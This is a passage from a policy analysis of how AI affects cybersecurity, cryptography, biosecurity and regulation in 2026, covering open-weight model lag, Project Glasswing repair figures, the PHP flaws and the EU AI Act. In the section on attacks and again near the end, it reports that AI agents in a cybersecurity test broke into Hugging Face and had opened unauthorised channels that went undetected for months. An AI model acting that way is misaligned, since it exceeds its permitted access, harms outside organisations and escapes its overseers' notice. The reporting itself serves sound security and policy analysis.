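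Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of this. They write that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and that restricting access may help in the short run. So they disagree with Toner only slightly, mostly because they fear that temporary restrictions will become permanent. A fixed expiry date would ease some of that fear, though a government could still renew the restriction.

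### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best available measure of how much time defenders have is the lag between frontier models and open-weight ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back from the day a developer published a model's parameters to the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. Epoch AI, a research institute, does something similar with its own index of general capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete.

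Others measure hacking skill specifically. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and AISI both tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks its successor, GLM-5.3, on an Epoch index. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI.

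| What the test measures | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release | Raschka |
| General ability | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release | Raschka |
| General ability | The best since January 2026, on average | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Length of tasks | Leading models | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
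| Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | CAISI |
| Hacking, separate skills | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Hacking, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Under 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Hacking, newer simulated attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months | AISI |

Most of these estimates fall between two and seven months. The lag in hacking has shrunk from the 6 to 10 months that AISI found through most of 2025, though by December 2026 AISI thought it had stayed about the same since the summer. The lag in general ability shows no such trend, and Epoch AI's average is slightly higher than its earlier estimate of three months.

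Estimates of the lag depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private ones. One likely explanation is that developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not. General ability can also be a poor guide to a particular danger. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when it came out in July. But Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the model scored 32.2% on a test of hacking skill, while the best American models averaged 76.2%.

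Even an accurate estimate of the lag in months doesn't show how much better closed models are, because that also depends on how fast models improve. By Mozilla's figures, the length of tasks that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If the doubling time halved, the same lag would mean tasks three times as long. Defenders with closed models would then have a larger advantage, but the models attackers could download would also improve in larger steps.

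Defenders may have more or less time than the lag. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case they could have warned defenders before any release. But criminals who bypass the safeguards on a closed model don't have to wait for an open one.

### Moonshot's filter and American chip rules

Moonshot, a Beijing company, tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to hackers before publishing its parameters on 4 November 2026. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data and from the simulated environments in which the model practised, but kept material on ordinary programming. The company said it did not want to publish a model that raised the limit of what AI can do in hacking. On Moonshot's own test, the filtered model scored 81% and an unfiltered version scored 90.5%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi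 K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous version scored 33%.

The filter thus removed 9.5 of the 57.5 points the model would otherwise have gained, about a sixth. The two versions came out about three months apart, so if skill rose steadily in between, the filter delayed it by about two weeks. Two weeks may be an underestimate, because differences in skill change scores less when the scores are near 100%. The filtered model failed twice as often, 19% of the time instead of 9.5%.

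AISI's December tests suggest that filtering had a modest practical effect. In three simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Filtering still has one advantage over training a model to refuse, because a criminal has to teach the model the missing skill instead of just removing its refusals. However, filtering also deprives defenders of that skill, and Moonshot itself argues that open-weight models help organisations check their own software.

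American restrictions on exports of advanced chips could have a larger effect on the lag. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that export controls can keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, but a shortage of chips could still make Chinese companies slower to match the most advanced models.

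But companies outside China also publish strong models. On 3 December, by Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. Without Chinese open-weight models, the lag would have been about six months instead of three. Chip rules aimed at China could add about three months to the lag at present, or more if Amazon fell further behind or the United States also restricted its own companies. The rules would not remove models that people have already downloaded.

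### Time available and time needed

A buffer is long enough only if defenders can finish their work before it ends. The next table compares how long several kinds of defensive work take against a lag of four to seven months, which covers most of the estimates for hacking.

| Defensive work | Time needed | Is four to seven months enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Installing a fix on a well-maintained computer | Days or weeks | Yes |
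| Installing a fix on equipment that nobody updates regularly | Months or longer | Often not |
| Replacing vulnerable encryption at a leading technology company | More than half a year, as an emergency | Barely |
| Replacing encryption across an economy | About ten years | No |

Once somebody has found a flaw and written a fix, the relevant period is the days or weeks between the fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers, rather than the open-weight lag. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied this period, called the "patch gap", in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. In their experiments with the Firefox browser, the open-weight GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks within the gap. Software companies therefore need to shorten the gap, because delaying the next open-weight model would not help against one that is already public.

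Encryption takes much longer to replace because it is built into browsers, payment cards, cars and industrial machinery, and both ends of a connection have to support the new method. Researchers showed in 2005 that SHA-1, a formula websites used to prove their identity, was weaker than its designers intended. The main browsers kept accepting it for that purpose until 2017. In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave organisations until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers.

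By the cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule, an organisation is already too late to change its encryption if *x* + *y* > *z*, where *x* is how long its information must stay secret, *y* is how long the change will take, and *z* is the time until somebody can break the old encryption. The secrecy period counts because a spy can copy encrypted files today and read them once the means exist. A hospital that must keep records private for 20 years and needs five years to change its systems would need 25 years' warning to protect everything. Mosca was thinking of quantum computers, but the rule applies equally to weaknesses that AI finds.

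A few extra months are useful even for a ten-year task like replacing encryption. Organisations do this one system at a time, so a country that starts with its banks and power stations becomes a little safer each month. The extra time is most valuable for work that defenders can almost finish before the capability spreads. If a hospital needs eight months to update its equipment and has seven, one more month could let it finish in time.

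### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the US government urged organisations to move faster to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) post-quantum standards. Eight large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained the urgency by disclosing that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026), CyberScoop took the statement as a strong sign that no general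 collapse of cryptography was near.

The companies told the government first, restricted access to the findings, and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping anyone develop attacks on widely used cryptography. They had planned to replace their own encryption several years from now, but have moved that up to the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. This is close to what Toner recommends, because the secrecy is a limited form of nonproliferation and the companies are using the extra time to adapt.

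It is uncertain how long the secrecy can last. Two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that others could too, and the companies point out in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the discoveries date from September 2026, that companies release models as capable as the ones used to make them three months after that, and that open-weight models follow after another four to seven months. Anyone could then have a comparable model starting sometime between April and July 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI might finish in time, but an organisation working to the British deadline of 2035 would not. The real interval could be much longer if the discoveries also required rare expertise or a great deal of computing. It could be shorter because other researchers now know from the announcement that there is something to find.

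Secrecy has other drawbacks. The companies named no algorithms, so a bank can't tell which of its systems are most exposed, although the official advice is to adopt the new standards either way. Kapoor and Narayanan's concern about concentrated power also applies, because a government that knows of a weakness could use it for spying while everyone else is still changing systems.

Anthropic was more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes in detail two earlier findings, neither of which affected a system in use. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was not among the standards that organisations are now adopting, but its failure shows that newer cryptography can have undiscovered weaknesses too. Organisations that have to replace their encryption anyway can prepare for this by making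 the algorithms easy to change, so that the next replacement requires a software update rather than new equipment.

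## Do defences keep up with attackers who use AI?

A hospital and a criminal can both use an AI model to find flaws in the hospital's software. Who gains more depends on the offence-defence balance. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that this balance can shift just because both sides put in more effort, often favouring attackers at first and defenders later. Events in 2026 offer a first, rough test of this idea in cybersecurity. Biology needs separate treatment because both attacks and defences there depend on slow physical work.

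### Why attackers may gain first

Military analysts often express the balance between attack and defence as a ratio of costs. If an invader must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this ratio can change as both budgets grow. Doubling both budgets could help the defender a great deal if it lets them extend a wall from half a border to the whole of it. Half a wall is nearly useless because the invader goes round it, but a complete one may stop the invasion.

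Their model of software works in a similar way. Suppose a program contains *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each searching at random, and the defender removes every flaw it finds. The attacker can then expect to be left with

*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

flaws to exploit. Take a program with 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, their lists hardly overlap and the attacker keeps about nine. If each finds 50, the attacker keeps 25. But if each finds 90 the attacker is back to nine, and if each finds all 100 the attacker has none. Better search tools for both sides help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and help the defender after that.

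Garfinkel and Dafoe also vary the assumptions. If both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better. If programmers add new flaws faster than defenders remove old ones, the defender may never reach the point where more searching favours defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded in 2019 that the short-term effect of automated search was ambiguous.

The model's least realistic assumption today is that finding a flaw removes it. Suppose defenders repair only a share *f* of the flaws they find. The attacker's expected total becomes *A* × (1 − *f* × *D*/*N*), which gives these results for the program with 100 flaws:

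| Flaws each side finds | Left to the attacker if defenders repair all they find | If they repair half | If they repair one in eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 46.9 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 79.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 87.5 |

If defenders repair half or less of the flaws they find, there is no turning point, and better tools for both sides help the attacker however good the tools become. So the share of flaws that defenders repair matters as much as the number they find.

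Defenders can improve these odds by starting first. They have the source code and can search it before releasing a product, and they can copy one repair to millions of machines. If they repaired 90 of the 100 flaws before attackers had found 10, only about one of the attackers' 10 would still be usable.

But a repair protects only the people who install it, and during the patch gap attackers can use the published repair to develop an attack on everyone else. A clinic that never updates its software may have been safer while nobody knew about the flaw.

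### How much did early access for defenders achieve?

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing by giving early access to Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain essential software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), most of them found hundreds of serious flaws each within a month. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

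In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations and said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to repairing them. By October, it had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws that the project found between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic thought the true impact was at least five times higher because only some partners had answered its survey.

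The 129,000 flaws have been found, but not necessarily repaired. Repair figures are clearest for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic searches this software itself and publishes a running count (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
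| The firm confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
| The software's maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| The maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a repair | 629 |

Maintainers had repaired about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and fewer than 2% of all those flagged. Some of the reports were recent, and 3,225 had gone out without an outside review, so a few may have been mistaken. But recent reports explain only part of the delay. When Anthropic published its first figures in May, maintainers had repaired 75 of 530 serious flaws, or about one in seven, and the company expected many more repairs soon. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

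Companies repair their own code much faster. Business customers used an Anthropic security tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while the open-source programme had produced 75 repairs of serious flaws after months of work. The model's column where defenders repair every flaw roughly describes Firefox, and the column where they repair one in eight roughly describes much volunteer-run software.

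Critics doubt that Glasswing achieved even this much. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs in the detailed ledger that Anthropic keeps alongside its dashboard. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it isn't neutral, but the dashboard and the ledger do disagree. Its researcher Patrick Garrity found a similar gap in September, when the dashboard showed 421 repairs and the ledger 202. Maintainers sometimes release a repair without announcing it, which might explain part of the gap. Outsiders can't check, because Anthropic withholds the details of most flaws until users have had time to update. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that this amounts to asking people to trust the company.

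The flaws may also be less serious than the totals suggest. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor.

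Garrity also counts more than 1,600 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger and treats them as a sign of failure. Under Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, they are partly good news. If separate searchers keep finding the same flaws, defenders are probably finding many of the flaws that attackers would find. This helps only if someone fixes them. Otherwise, a criminal with a similar AI model will probably find the flaws already in maintainers' queue.

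So far, VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 publicly listed flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding. Defenders may have fixed the others first, or most of them may be of little use to criminals. Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed. The figure is mildly reassuring about the flaws on the list, but it doesn't show how many of the unrepaired flaws criminals will use once they have better tools.

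Other companies and researchers can now get similar help. Anthropic offers vetted security staff three levels of access, with fewer safeguards at each successive level. In one of its tests, the safeguards blocked 46 of 50 hacking tasks at the first level and none at the second. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan describe OpenAI's cybersecurity grants and Glasswing as important but insufficient. They want the same AI-assisted testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and bug bounties for products made outside the technology industry.

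### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP, which for more than a decade contained two flaws that could let an outsider take control of a web server. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers noticed worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but the bugs were left unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif turned them into working attacks with help from AI and privately told the PHP Foundation, which supports the language.

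The foundation acknowledged that it had found one of the flaws in 2024 and then stalled for months. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the foundation asked the companies that depend on PHP to pay for the language's security.

PHP's developers planned to release the fix on Thursday 22 October. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, and details of the flaws leaked on 20 October. An anonymous post spread through screenshots, and a security company then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real (Daubois, 2026, *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*). The developers brought the release forward to 21 October.

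Many website operators were unprepared. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes them spending the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the patch and whether it had installed. Much of the advice circulating was wrong because the leak, though accurate about the severity, got most of the details wrong. TechTarget reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

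The feared wave of break-ins did not come. In late October the security commentator Adrian Sanabria had seen evidence of successful attacks on decoy servers, which researchers set up to attract hackers, but none of real breaches. He thought defenders had been lucky. The flaws were very hard to exploit, and none of the published attack programs seemed to work. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reports that another flaw reopened the same route for attackers a month later.

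By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. As with the year 2000 bug, the fact that little damage occurred could mean either that the repairs worked or that the threat was exaggerated. The attack was difficult, which suggests that operators had more time than they feared, but they could not have known that on 21 October. The next such flaw may be easier to exploit.

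The case also shows how AI can increase the risk from known bugs. Large software projects have long lists of bugs that they have put off fixing because nobody could exploit them, and that reason gets weaker as AI improves. The two-year delay, however, had little to do with AI, since developers could have removed the bug in 2024 with the tools they had then.

### Did attacks increase?

In November 2026, CyberScoop reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed models. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but no more original, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

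This finding is encouraging about what defences can do, but it is weaker evidence of how well organisations are actually protected, because many don't follow good practice. It also covers only attacks the NCSC saw, and the most skilful attackers are the most likely to go unseen.

Figures from Japan suggest that the gap between possible and actual protection is large. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is a rise from fewer than seven reports a day to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't show how many. Many customers may report one break-in at a shared supplier, and publicity can prompt firms to report incidents they would once have ignored. Still,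 a rise of nearly eight times is hard to explain by changes in reporting alone.

On 5 December the FBI added a warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported.

Some of the year's break-ins had no human attacker. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found in August that about 700 agents had taken part. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. Ordinary defences failed against these agents much as they fail against people, but arrest and prison, which deter some criminals, can't deter a program.

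AI may also expose organisations that used to be safe because they weren't worth attacking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hacking a school brings a criminal $2,000 on average. If each attempt takes $5,000 of skilled work, the criminal will leave schools alone and go after banks. If AI cuts the cost to $50, schools become profitable targets even though their defences haven't changed. The NCSC's description of attacks as cheaper and more persistent fits this pattern.

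### When repairs cause damage

Installing patches faster can also cause outages. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, separate failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. But the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to hurried patching of flaws that AI had found.

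One agency's outage is weak evidence of a general problem, but similar failures have happened before. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. Organisations test updates before installing them to avoid such failures, but attackers can use the time that testing takes. Operators therefore have to weigh the risk of a faulty update against the risk of a break-in. As AI shortens the time attackers need, it makes more sense to install updates sooner and accept more failures.

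Companies can reduce both risks by installing an update on a few machines first and making it easy to undo. Using AI to write the repairs is less certain to help. The Hacker News cites work by the companies 1Password and Veracode showing that these repairs can introduce new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe's favourable outcome depends on defenders removing flaws faster than programmers add them.

### Who stays exposed?

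Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks. Many of these organisations were already failing at basic security. In 2024 criminals broke into Change Healthcare, which processes American medical claims, through a system that did not require a second proof of identity at login. They stole data on about 190 million people. The same year, an attack on Synnovis, which tests blood for London hospitals, led the hospitals to postpone more than 10,000 appointments.

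Water companies are in a similar position. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported in 2024 that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 violated basic requirements, and that some had never changed their default passwords. The EPA had tried in 2023 to make states check water companies' cybersecurity, but withdrew the rule after several states and industry groups sued. People knew how to fix these problems and had the means to, but the government could not get them fixed.

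An organisation's size matters less than whether somebody competent maintains its systems. A school with ten computers that uses a large company's online email service gets repairs as soon as the company makes them, without doing anything. A large hospital with a ten-year-old scanner may have to wait for the manufacturer, and then take the scanner out of use while someone installs and tests the update. Sanabria lists old home routers and office storage devices, which their owners may never update, among the places where PHP is found. He considers these a low risk as long as they can't be reached from the internet.

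Moving small organisations to well-maintained online services would therefore protect many of them at once. But one failure at a supplier could then affect thousands of customers, as the Synnovis attack did on a smaller scale. Where old equipment has to stay, operators can keep it on a separate network so that an attacker who breaks into the office email can't reach the pumps or scanners.

Defences in 2026 kept up best in software that a well-staffed company maintains and updates centrally. They fell behind in volunteer-run projects and in organisations that can't install repairs quickly, and the Japanese figures suggest that these weaknesses are already causing harm. The companies' December disclosure concerned a different weakness, in the mathematical methods of cryptography. One year of events can't show whether defenders have passed the turning point in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but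 finding flaws faster won't get them there while volunteers repair only one reported flaw in eight.

### Can AI help a novice with dangerous biology?

A chatbot can supply information about biological weapons, but not the materials, equipment or practical skill needed to make them. Experienced biologists often learn practical skills, such as handling a pipette or noticing that a sample has gone cloudy, by working beside someone who already has them.

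Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies nonetheless released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards, because the companies' tests could not rule out that the models would give meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. Most such tests measure what a model knows or how well it plans, not whether a person could do the work with its advice.

Hong and colleagues tested this in a laboratory in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that stood in for work with viruses. The investigators did not know who was in which group.

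Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. None of these differences was statistically significant. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. AI could therefore have hindered people slightly, made no difference or helped considerably.

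The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that the models gave no help. Only nine people finished the core tasks, and a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of such a low success rate. The result also doesn't cover groups whose members have different skills, or trained biologists, who already have hands-on skill and might gain more from a model's knowledge.

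The trial's main limitation is its age, because models have improved greatly since mid-2025 and people have had more practice using them. Better models may help more with troubleshooting, for example by examining photographs of a failed experiment. Automated laboratories that run experiments for paying customers could also replace some manual skill, which gives them a reason to check who their customers are. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with current models to find out how much of the barrier remains.

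### Why a vaccine is not like a patch

Governments have a chance to stop a biological attack early, when the attacker orders synthetic DNA from one of the specialist companies that supply laboratories. A company can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, do this voluntarily and by its own estimate account for about 80% of the market. A malicious buyer can still look for a seller in the rest of the market that doesn't check.

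Governments have been slow to close this gap. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace that policy within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement. Britain's 2024 guidance was voluntary. A requirement on federally funded buyers does not cover people who pay privately, so a rule that applied to every seller would give more protection.

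Screening of DNA orders is the part of biological defence that most resembles software. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in the journal Science that screening programs missed some harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. The programs' makers released an update that caught most, but not all, of the redesigned proteins. As with other software, the update protects only if DNA sellers install it.

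The defences that come after an attack are much slower. The first is noticing the outbreak. The first known patient in the West African Ebola epidemic fell ill in December 2013, but laboratories did not identify the virus until March 2014. Testing wastewater can reveal an infection before many people see a doctor, but most programmes look for diseases chosen in advance, so they could miss a new one. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample would detect more diseases but costs more.

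Protective equipment, if there is enough of it, works against an airborne disease that nobody has identified yet. In early 2020 the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks, which filter out most airborne particles. Officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion. The government had handed out many masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not fully replaced them. Stockpiles need money every year, even when there is no emergency, and legislatures find that money easy to cut.

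Vaccine development has become faster but still takes months. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna had doses ready for a first trial about six weeks later. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December, 326 days after the genome was published. Most of that time went on trials and manufacturing, so AI that designs vaccines faster would shorten only a small part of the process.

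In 2021 the G7 group of rich democracies backed a target of 100 days from identifying a threat to having a vaccine ready. Meeting that target would depend on preparing factories, trial sites and prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses beforehand. But in August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna and Pfizer had developed quickly.

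Without other measures, even a vaccine that took only 100 days would arrive after most people had been infected. Cases that double every five days grow about a millionfold in that time. If masks, cleaner indoor air and isolation of the sick stretched the doubling time to ten days, cases would grow about a thousandfold, and the vaccine could protect many more people.

A software company can copy a repair to a million computers overnight at almost no cost, but a vaccine needs a separate dose for each person, along with refrigeration, nurses and the patient's consent. An owner can restore a computer by removing a failed update, but nobody can withdraw an injection, so regulators insist on trials first. Defenders also can't search the human body for weaknesses and remove them all in advance, the way Mozilla can with Firefox.

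Biological defence in 2026 therefore relied more on the difficulty of making a weapon than on the ability to respond to one. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that mid-2025 models had not removed that difficulty for novices, but it may not last. Screening rules could take effect within a year or two if governments made them compulsory. Better ventilation, mask stockpiles and vaccine factories would take longer, and governments would have to pay for them while the risk still seemed remote.

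## Can laws, institutions and professional norms change fast enough?

Compulsory screening of DNA orders could start within a year or two only if governments wrote the rules faster than they usually do. Rules trail technology, which is known as the pacing problem, partly because of procedure. A legislature must notice a problem, agree on a law and give an agency power to act. The agency must then consult the public, write detailed rules and defend them in court. In most countries an agency must go through slow, burdensome procedures whenever it changes course, according to *Advancing Resilience through Law* (2018), and governments have generally not taken up proposals for more flexible systems. The procedures also do some good, because they let people who would bear a rule's costs object to it.

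A rule that is partly out of date can still save lives, but people who want no rules can use the pacing problem as an excuse. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) cites the historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, who found that industrialists in the age of steam argued that rapid innovation made rules obsolete. Deadly boiler explosions remained frequent into the early 1900s.

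### Too early to know, too late to change

Faster procedures would not be enough, because lawmakers also have to know what to regulate. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, firms and customers have organised themselves around the technology, and changing it is expensive. One of Collingridge's examples was an early royal commission on motor cars, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

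Collingridge advised relying less on prediction and preferring decisions that are easy to correct later. An AI company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Publishing a model's parameters therefore needs more caution than selling access to the same model, even if the two look equally safe at release.

### Four ways to govern a new technology

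Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, sort the tools for governing new technologies by whether they work before or after harm occurs and whether they tend to permit or restrict the technology. The table includes their example for each.

| | Permits the technology | Restricts the technology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before harm | Risk analysis (a new chemical) | Precaution (genetic modification of a flu virus) |
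| After harm | Resilience (AI) | Liability (a self-driving car accident) |

In risk analysis, officials estimate how likely and how serious a harm is, then choose measures that reduce it to an acceptable level. This suits a new chemical, which laboratories can test and compare with similar ones. It works badly when data are scarce, because analysts have to fill the gaps with assumptions. Estimates of the risk from dioxins and related chemicals have differed by a factor of 1,600 despite being based on the same experiments.

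Under the precautionary approach, a developer must show that a technology is safe before using it. Marchant and Stevens recommend this approach for research that makes influenza viruses more contagious, since an escape could be catastrophic and irreversible. They object to using it more widely mainly because it usually ignores the harm of going without a technology. Its supporters have also mostly avoided saying how much evidence of danger should trigger a restriction, or what a developer would have to show to have the restriction lifted.

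Liability means that courts make whoever caused a harm pay for it. It doesn't depend on forecasts, it compensates victims and it gives companies a reason to be careful. But victims have to prove what hurt them, and the company may be bankrupt by the time they do. Marchant and Stevens imagine a person whose lungs are damaged by carbon nanotubes, tiny fibres that many firms use. The person might not know whose product was responsible, and the illness could take decades to appear. Liability can come late even when the defendants are rich and well known. Torreggiani and colleagues note that juries returned their first landmark verdicts against Meta and YouTube over harm to young people only in 2026.

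Resilience limits the damage after something goes wrong, but people have to prepare for it beforehand. Marchant and Stevens suggest procedural measures, such as regular reviews of a rule, laws that expire unless legislators renew them, and monitoring of products already on sale. They also suggest practical ones, such as stockpiles, product recalls and kill switches, as well as back-up regulatory programmes that take effect only if harm occurs. These back-up programmes are a good answer to the pacing problem, because legislators can take their time agreeing on a rule before anybody needs it.

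Marchant and Stevens recommended managing AI through resilience because they thought the danger from superintelligence too "diffuse and distant" to justify giving up AI's benefits. They proposed watching for early signs of harm and installing kill switches. Their judgement was reasonable in 2017, but a kill switch is useful only if somebody notices the problem. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had first opened unauthorised channels in May. Torreggiani and colleagues report that OpenAI did not detect the channels until mid-July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach.

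Marchant and Stevens argue that serious and irreversible harms call for precaution. By that standard, governments should be as cautious with an AI system that could help make a virus more contagious as with the influenza research. They also argue that strong resilience measures reduce the need for precaution, so a country that has prepared well can be more permissive.

### The EU AI Act, from 2021 to 2028

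The European Union set out to regulate AI before most of the harm occurred. The European Commission proposed an AI Act on 21 April 2021, according to the Council of the European Union's *Timeline*. National governments agreed on their position in December 2022, six days after the release of ChatGPT. Negotiators then had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had not covered. They reached a deal in December 2023, and the act came into force on 1 August 2024.

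The act's main requirements concern high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. Stand-alone high-risk systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026. But on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement, and the European Parliament approved it the following June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The postponement came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into products such as lifts and toys has until 2 August 2028.

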